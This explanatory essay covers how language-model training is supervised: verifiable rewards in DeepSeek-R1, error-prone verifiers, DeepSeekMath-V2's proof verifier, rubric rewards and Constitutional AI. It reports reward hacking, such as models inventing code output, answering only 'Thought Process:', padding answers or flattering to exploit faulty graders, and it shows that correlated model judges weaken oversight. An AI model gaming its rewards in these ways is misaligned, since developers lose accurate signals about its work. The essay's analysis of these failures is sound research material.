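| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
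| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers that a judge prefers) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Automatic checks account for most of the improvement in mathematics, and R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on two tests. But judges much preferred the ordinary chat model's answers to R1-Zero's. R1 overtook the chat model on AlpacaEval only in the last stage, which introduced the preference rewards and raised its score from 62.1% to 87.6%. R1's training therefore combined rule-based grading for reasoning with reward models, trained on judgements of quality and safety, for the rest. Those judgements were partly automatic too, since DeepSeek-V3 made the 66,000 comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model.

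DeepSeek put the cost of training both models at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. This figure excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which supplied most of what the models knew.

### Labels that grow with computing power

A verifier grades the model's output, which makes RLVR a form of supervisory correction. But developers can scale it almost like pretraining. With twice the computing power, a model can write twice as many answers, and the verifier can label them with almost no extra work. Developers take those labels as they are and rely on quantity. RLVR revived direct scaling when Sutskever and others were warning that human text would run out. It is also closer than pretraining to what Sutton had in mind, because the model learns from its own attempts.

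The supply of useful labels is still limited. Once a model answers a question correctly all 16 times, it learns nothing from further attempts, so the developer needs harder questions with reliable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* says this kind of training requires hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation.

By early 2026 the data industry had moved in the same direction. Scale AI, which helps developers such as Google DeepMind and Meta train their models, said that over half of its training work involved reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Chetan Rane, its head of product for this area, thought the share had probably been less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale sells the environments in which models practise, so it benefits if customers believe that reinforcement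 learning is the future of training. The figure also describes Scale's own business, not how developers divide their computing power. Rane added that the skills generalize only to a limited extent, which may well be true but would also help Scale sell a separate environment for each skill.

### Tasks that are cheap to repeat

A task can be easy to check and still be a poor source of labels. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. For a programming task, a developer can copy the same software project a thousand times. Checking whether a model ordered the right item from an online shop is just as easy, but Amazon would soon block a thousand programs practising on its checkout page. The essay suggests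 this is an underrated reason models were slower to learn to operate computers than to write code.

Building replicas of popular websites currently takes developers a lot of labour, but models that program well may soon do it themselves. According to the essay, this would probably lead to rapid progress on computer use. Replicas are much less useful for training models to win a court case or build a company, because each attempt takes months or years and nobody can rerun the same events with one decision changed.

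DeepSeek's results offer some support for this argument. R1 improved on DeepSeek-V3 by 7 points in fixing software bugs and by 41 points in competition mathematics. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. The tests existed, but running them millions of times was impractical.

Developers are betting that practice on many repeatable tasks will produce general skills that carry over to tasks that can't be repeated. The essay treats this as an open empirical question, and Rane's remark about generalization gives some reason to doubt it.

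### The verifier as a fallible labeller

Even simple verifiers make mistakes. One that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In one study, which used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These results suggest that DeepSeek's preference for rules was sensible.

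Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, work out what random errors do to the reward. Let R be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the reward the verifier gives. With a false positive rate p and a false negative rate q, a wrong answer earns 1 with probability p, and a right answer earns 1 with probability 1 − q. A single formula covers both cases:

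E[r | R] = p + (1 − p − q)R

Setting R = 0 gives p, and setting R = 1 gives 1 − q.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If a share a of the answers is right, that average is expected to be p + (1 − p − q)a, which leaves:

- for a right answer: (1 − p − q)(1 − a)
- for a wrong answer: −(1 − p − q)a

With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − a and −a. Constant random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by 1 − p − q. The signal favours the same answers when p + q is less than 1, disappears when p + q = 1, and reverses when p + q is greater than 1.

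Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers right, p is 5% and q is 20%. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are right and the verifier accepts 80 of them. It also accepts 45 of the 900 wrong answers, so 45 of the 125 rewarded answers, or 36%, are wrong. That would be an alarming error rate in a dataset for SFT, but reinforcement learning still pushes the model in the right direction, because a right answer earns a reward 80% of the time and a wrong one only 5%. Once half the model's answers are right, only 25 of 425 rewarded answers, or about 6%, are wrong.

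Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to the whole course of training. Their title asks whether errors change only the rate of learning or also its outcome. In a simplified mathematical model of GRPO, the share of wrong answers b changes as follows:

db/dt = −η × (1 − p − q)/σ × b²(1 − b)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. In the example above, (1 − p − q)/σ is 0.75/0.331 = 2.27, while a perfect verifier would give 1/0.3 = 3.33. The model would start learning at about 68% of the speed it would have with a perfect verifier, and would still approach perfect accuracy.

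The last mistakes take much longer to remove if the verifier rejects some right answers. Late in training, b shrinks in proportion to 1/t² when q is zero, but only 1/t when it is not. Cutting the remaining mistakes to a tenth therefore requires t to grow about 3.2-fold when q is zero and 10-fold when it is not. If the model never gets a question right (b = 1), training doesn't help, because there is no success to reinforce.

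### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by deliberately corrupting the rewards used to train a 3-billion-parameter model to program. Accuracy rose when p + q was below 1 and fell when it was above 1. But slower learning can mean a worse model, because a developer's budget is finite. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model in this experiment scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With p + q = 0.7, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

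Other experiments in their survey found both more and less tolerance:

- Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which the formula does not predict.
- El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time, with a KL penalty and without clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the largest losses may partly reflect their settings.
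- Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Replacing 10% of them cost 1.5 points on average, and replacing all of them cost 9.8. They also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

If the developer knows p and q, they can correct for random errors. Cai and colleagues replace each reward r with (r − p)/(1 − p − q). With p = 5% and q = 20%, an accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.267 and a rejected one gets −0.067. The reward for a right answer averages 0.8 × 1.267 − 0.2 × 0.067 = 1, and the reward for a wrong one averages 0.05 × 1.267 − 0.95 × 0.067 = 0, as with a perfect verifier. Standardizing the rewards within each group after this step would cancel the correction.

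They also have a version that needs only q. To estimate q during training, the program uses a small language model to recheck a sample of rejected answers. Both versions assume that errors do not depend on what the answer says. With Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, the version that needs only q failed even when given the true error rates.

### Errors that a model can seek out

The formula is reassuring only while p stays constant. If a faulty verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, training makes the phrase more common, so p rises. Once every answer contains the phrase, p is 100%, all advantages are zero and learning stops.

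Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such faults into a verifier for sums of long decimal numbers. Their models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct verifier. The effects depended on the kind of error:

| Error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
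| Rejecting right answers in a common format | Slower learning until the model dropped the format |
| Accepting answers close to the right one | Plateau below the normal level |
| Accepting any answer with the word "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepting any answer with the word "python" | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Both faulty verifiers accepted every right answer, so q was zero and p + q could never exceed 1. Under the formula, learning should at worst have stopped. It reversed with "python" because the model began writing Python-like code and then made up the code's output, instead of simply adding the word to an otherwise normal answer.

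Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a given pattern. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If answers with a certain pattern are right only 10% of the time, the pattern's conditional advantage is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Patterns that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value tended to disappear before training could reinforce them.

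The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. In one test, the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the right one. The team then made it stricter by accepting near misses on one side only. The stricter verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because this verifier pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

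False rejections did much less harm, even when extreme. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Using a correct verifier on some steps also helped. One step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. Even then, the models generally kept using the pattern alongside correct reasoning.

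These faults were artificial, and a real one may be harder for a model to find. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a popular set of programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. A model trained on them for 800 steps did not learn to exploit the gaps, and the gaps did not affect its accuracy on new problems. In another study, which used a language model as the verifier, 94% of the trained model's answers were eventually just the words "Thought Process:", which the verifier accepted. Both verifiers made systematic errors, but only the second made one that the model could easily repeat on any question.

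### "Spurious Rewards"

If a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn one. Then p + q = 1, and the model should learn nothing. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) nevertheless reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The effect of random rewards was weak or negative for Llama and OLMo2 models, and it largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

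Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping. If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but one with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely choices more than likely ones, so even random rewards can push a model towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code, which happens to help it with mathematics, but the same kind of habit was disastrous in the arithmetic experiment.

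Other researchers suspect that the model's training data included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. This would explain why the gain was smaller on a newer competition.

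*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation, arguing that under random rewards, clipping mainly makes the model's choices less varied and is too weak to act as a learning signal. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which memorization by Qwen cannot explain.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) makes memorization an even less complete explanation. It replaced the problems with random tokens, keeping only an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on the last line in a set format. Trained on these prompts with random rewards, a version of OLMo-2 improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems it had not trained on. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

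This training data contained no problems that the model could have memorised, and the rewards carried no information about correctness. The most likely explanation is that training reinforced behaviour the instruction had already prompted, perhaps including the format the grader required. All three explanations may be partly right, since the experiments used different models, prompts and settings.

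So an improvement after RLVR is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier, unless the researchers also tried random rewards and used a test newer than the model. *DeepSeek-R1* does not report a run with random rewards. DeepSeek removed training text that matched its test questions but concedes that this would miss paraphrases. R1's result on CNMO 2024 is stronger evidence, because DeepSeek says the base model's data ended before that competition. R1 scored 78.8%, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

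### Audits of answer keys

So far, most reference answers have been correct. But people and programs write them too, and are most likely to make mistakes on the difficult problems that developers now need.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs with tests meant to check whether a repair is correct. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. This figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests cause models to fail and so are more likely to turn up among the problems audited. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the full set would be at least 16.4%.

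Wrong repairs can also pass the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a program searched for repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed, and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems sampled.

In 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, were also faulty. The two percentages do not show which benchmark is more reliable, because OpenAI chose its SWE-bench Verified sample from problems that models often failed.

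FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. An error in a problem does not always mean that its reference answer was wrong, but the rate is still high for a collection that many people treated as a reliable measure.

Faulty problems matter more as models improve. Suppose that 82 of 500 problems reject every correct solution, and that a model solves 95% of the other 418. It fails about 103 problems, and about 80% of those failures come from the faulty problems. In GRPO training, a faulty problem does no harm while all 16 answers in its group fail, because their advantages are all zero. But if one answer passes by exploiting a gap in the tests, its advantage is 3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16.

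## DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained verifier for mathematical proofs

DeepSeek-R1's verifier checked only final answers, so faulty reasoning earned full reward whenever the answer was right. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. Rewarding the first answer makes a model more likely to use the same faulty method again.

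Proofs are harder still to grade because they often have no final answer to check, and DeepSeek left them out of R1's training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., November 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that learned to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Its reward came from a second language model trained to find mistakes in proofs.

### A verifier that lists faults

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them:

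- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score on the same scale. Its reward in reinforcement learning was:

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore earns a reward of 0.5.

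This formula does not take the list of faults into account, so a verifier could give a bad proof the correct score of 0, cite a fault that does not exist and still earn full reward. DeepSeek was trying to remove the same weakness from mathematical reasoning, where a model can reach a right answer for a wrong reason.

### A check on the verifier

To fix this, experts also graded the verifier's analyses, according to whether the listed faults were real and whether they justified the score. DeepSeek used these grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's analysis, and included its score in the verifier's reward:

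R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

An analysis with the right score but only invented faults should now receive no reward. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

Those quality figures come from the meta-verifier, which also supplied the reward the verifier was trained to maximize. Gao and colleagues showed that a score used as a training reward can keep rising while true quality falls, so expert grades from before and after that training would have been better evidence. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the second check improved the verifier's explanations but not its ability to tell good proofs from bad ones. Better explanations are still useful because the model that writes the proofs uses them to revise its work.

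### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

DeepSeek then trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, the generator tended to call its proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is R_score × R_meta for the generator's assessment of its own proof, with the verifier's score now taking the place of the expert's. If the format is right and the assessment gets full marks from the meta-verifier, the rewards are:

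| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a higher reward for admitting a failure than for denying it, and its best strategy is to find and repair the faults before answering. But an accurate assessment here means one that agrees with the verifier. If the verifier misses a real error, the generator receives 1.00 for calling the proof perfect and at most 0.76 for scoring it 0. The generator would then learn to overlook the same errors as its verifier.

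### Automatic labels for harder proofs

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to label its proofs. DeepSeek first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to work from, then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
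3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives step 2, the proof gets a 1. The program discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

The automatic labels replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but give no figures.

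Like R1's training, DeepSeekMath-V2's training mixes supervisory correction with direct scaling. But R1's rule-based verifier checked outputs against reference answers and tests, while the accuracy of the automatic labels for proofs depends on how well the verifier and meta-verifier generalize from expert-graded examples to harder proofs.

### Competition results and their graders

For the hardest problems, the final model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round, it takes the 64 best proofs and pairs each with eight analyses from its checks, preferably ones that found faults. It writes a revised proof for each pair, and stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks.

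These are the results for the best proof of each problem:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8 |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3 |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human participant got 90.

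Mathematical experts graded these proofs. DeepSeek does not name them or describe them as independent, and it calls the graders in a further test, IMO-ProofBench, "our experts". The scores for other companies' models on IMO-ProofBench came from the test's creators, so DeepSeek's model and the others had different graders. All three competitions took place before DeepSeek published the model. DeepSeek reports no check for overlap between the competition problems and its training data, which is a bigger concern for the two contests from 2024.

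Because humans graded these results, they are still much stronger evidence than DeepSeek's comparison on 91 problems of its own, where its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's final verifier graded that comparison, and the generator had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier.

An alternative to a trained verifier is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six IMO problems in 2025. A formal check is much more reliable than a trained verifier's, but it requires both the problem and the proof to be written in the formal language.

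### Whether faults are easier to find than proofs

DeepSeek's design assumes that finding a fault is easier than writing a proof. This seems right for rejecting a proof, since one bad step is enough. Accepting a proof is harder, because the verifier has to check every step and can't cite any single step as evidence that the whole proof is correct.

The advantage also required training. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. As the generator improves, a single check becomes less likely to find a proof's errors, so DeepSeek runs many checks.

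Repeated checks are very effective if their mistakes are independent. If each check has only a 20% chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is 0.8⁶⁴, or less than one in a million.

Now suppose the verifier can never detect the flaw in 5% of bad proofs. If a generator writes 100 correct proofs and 900 bad ones, 45 bad proofs pass however many checks the developer runs. Even if every correct proof passes, 45 of the 145 accepted proofs, or 31%, are wrong. Further training on these labels would make proofs with undetected flaws more common.

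DeepSeek's competition system seems particularly exposed to this problem, because one model both wrote and checked the proofs. The results are somewhat reassuring, since the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs on the problems it did not fully solve. But the three competitions had only 24 problems in total, and DeepSeek does not report how often experts found an error in a proof that had passed every check.

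### Correlated errors between models

A developer could use a different company's model as the verifier, but different models also share mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much. Their starting point was an existing formula:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 90%, κ is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, and each model repeats half of the other's mistakes instead of a tenth. The team's version of κ also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and factors in the probability each model assigns to each option.

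They applied it to 130 open models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. Harder questions explained only a little of this trend.

The team also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since accurate models give the same correct answers. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. Their actual accuracies on the multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%.

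This is good evidence against treating a second model's approval as an independent check. The size of the problem for proofs is less clear, because the study measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and its models date from early 2025 or before. The results are also correlational. Goel and colleagues note that nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

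Differences between models are also useful in training. In a version of OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models, students improved more when their mistakes differed from their supervisors'. On questions that the weak supervisor got right but a student trained on ground truth got wrong, the student trained by the weak supervisor was right 42.2% of the time. It had apparently learned something new from the supervisor, as well as drawing on what it already knew.

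### Rubrics for medicine and science

Many useful answers, such as medical advice, are neither proofs nor final answers that a program can check against a reference answer. Developers can have a model grade them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. DeepSeek's verifier uses the same rubric for every proof, while in other fields each question often has its own rubric.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this at the data company Scale AI with about 20,000 questions in medicine and another 20,000 in science. Larger models wrote a rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. For a question about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, the rubric's criteria include the right formula, a safe dose and the reason for giving only part of the calculated amount at first.

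In one version of the method, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and "pitfalls" (mistakes to avoid) 0.9. An answer that meets one essential and one important criterion but makes one pitfall mistake scores 1.7/2.6 = 0.65. A second version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, worked slightly better.

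The team used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, to train Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a judge without a rubric on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was 7%.

A smaller experiment helps to separate the causes. The team trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations from it:

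| Source of the reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge with a model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Judge with a physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Judge with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A good part of the headline gain therefore comes from giving the judge information about the right answer, and a rubric is one way to do that.

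GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in training and also judged the main HealthBench results, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from answers that suit this particular judge. This objection applies less to the GPQA result because GPQA questions have fixed answers.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize bad reasoning steps in mathematics even when the final answer is correct.

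By August 2026, researchers at Scale AI and several universities were calling rubric-based training a standard way to improve models on tasks without checkable answers. This probably describes the research field fairly, but it does not show how much any particular developer relies on rubrics for its commercial models.

### Rubric dropout

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the same researchers, Yang, Guo and colleagues, measured what happens when this training runs longer. Scale Labs presented the work on its blog in September. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from a different source. Sonnet cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so using it to grade every training answer would have been expensive.

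On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B rose to a peak of 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The answers had turned into repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training every science answer ran to the maximum length. Other exploits seen in such training include flattery and self-praise, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

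Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to criteria that never change. If "well organized" appears in many rubrics, a model that starts every answer with a tidy list earns that reward each time. Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Dropout makes the reward for narrow strengths less predictable without changing which answers score higher on average. Suppose the program drops each criterion with a probability of 50%. One answer is 4 points better than the rest on a single criterion, and another is 1 point better on each of four. Both still lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. The team offers this as an intuition for why the method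 works and does not claim to have shown it.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge, peak | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Stronger judge, average of steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Training reward, average of steps 400–600 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

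Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who can run the stronger judge would do better to stop training at the peak, where dropout makes little difference.

The gain of about 2 points in medicine is also uncertain, because nearly every setting had only one training run. In the one case where the team ran the same dropout method twice, on a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 23.1% and 26.2%. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

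Some criteria are nearly identical, so dropping one of them leaves the reward mostly intact. With three near-copies and 50% dropout, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

### A better judge or a better rubric

A more accurate training judge helps more than dropout, but it does not solve the problem completely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the criteria that each judge had newly accepted during training. With the weak judge, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in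 medicine. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in almost the same proportions. The most common was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, such as giving the dose but not the timing. The similarity fits the evidence of shared blind spots, but it doesn't show that the judges err on the same answers.

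The rubric itself caused a different problem. In medicine, the panel of models compared answers from the model trained with the strong judge to answers from the original model. The panel chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

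Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than foreseeing every way it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues ran into the same difficulty a year earlier, when removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. A stronger judge cannot correct this systematic error, because it applies the same incomplete list more accurately.

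## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: how current models are supervised in training

OpenAI published how many contractors labelled InstructGPT's data and how often they agreed with each other, and DeepSeek listed how many questions of each kind it used for R1. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less about the models they sell today. They describe the kinds of supervisor they use, but rarely how many labels each provides or how often it is wrong. In 2026 they also began to report when they had delayed training because they wanted better safeguards, which is some indirect evidence of how much supervision limits them.

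### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's use of AI feedback goes back to *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues. The team wanted to build a chatbot that would not help with harmful requests, without paying people to compare large numbers of harmful answers. Instead, people wrote 16 short principles and a model applied them.

The first stage produces example answers for SFT:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply.
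2. A prompt asks the same model to criticize its answer according to one of the principles, which a program picks at random.
3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat with other principles.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the revised answers.

In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. It then criticizes this as an invasion of privacy, and its revised answer advises against the plan.

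The second stage replaces the human comparisons in RLHF with a model's. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a request, A and B, and a feedback model uses a principle to choose the better one. The label is the relative probability of the two choices. If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the label is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 in favour of A. Anthropic fits a reward model to these labels and trains the chatbot against it, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

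When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it was usually almost certain of its choice, and often overconfident. The team therefore limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model to score the two answers log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 points apart, while a label of 0.6 trains it to score them only 0.4 apart. The limit makes a single overconfident label much less damaging, but it also means that clear cases and close ones are treated almost alike.

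People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The reward model learned from 135,000 of their comparisons and about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons by the feedback model. Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbots less harmful than ones trained on human feedback alone, at a similar level of helpfulness. Chatbots trained for too long began adding the same comforting phrases to many answers, which looks like the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

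When the team asked for a revision without a written criticism first, small models did worse, but large models did nearly as well. The larger models could apparently already detect what was wrong with their answers, and the principle was enough to make them correct it. This reliance on the model's own ability to detect faults is also the method's weakness, because a model cannot correct a harm that it fails to detect, and a judge from the same family may well miss it too.

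### What Anthropic discloses about its current training

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have and gives reasons for most of its instructions. According to the announcement, Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates training data based on it, including conversations, answers that fit the constitution and rankings of possible answers. The rankings are preference labels, so a model still supplies some of the comparisons, as in 2022.

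Anthropic did not say in the announcement what share of the labels comes from Claude. Its system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, also lists human feedback and the training of chosen character traits, but gives no proportions. Without these figures, it is hard to place current Claude models on the range between direct scaling and supervisory correction. People write the principles and provide some feedback, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of the model's answers a person has judged.

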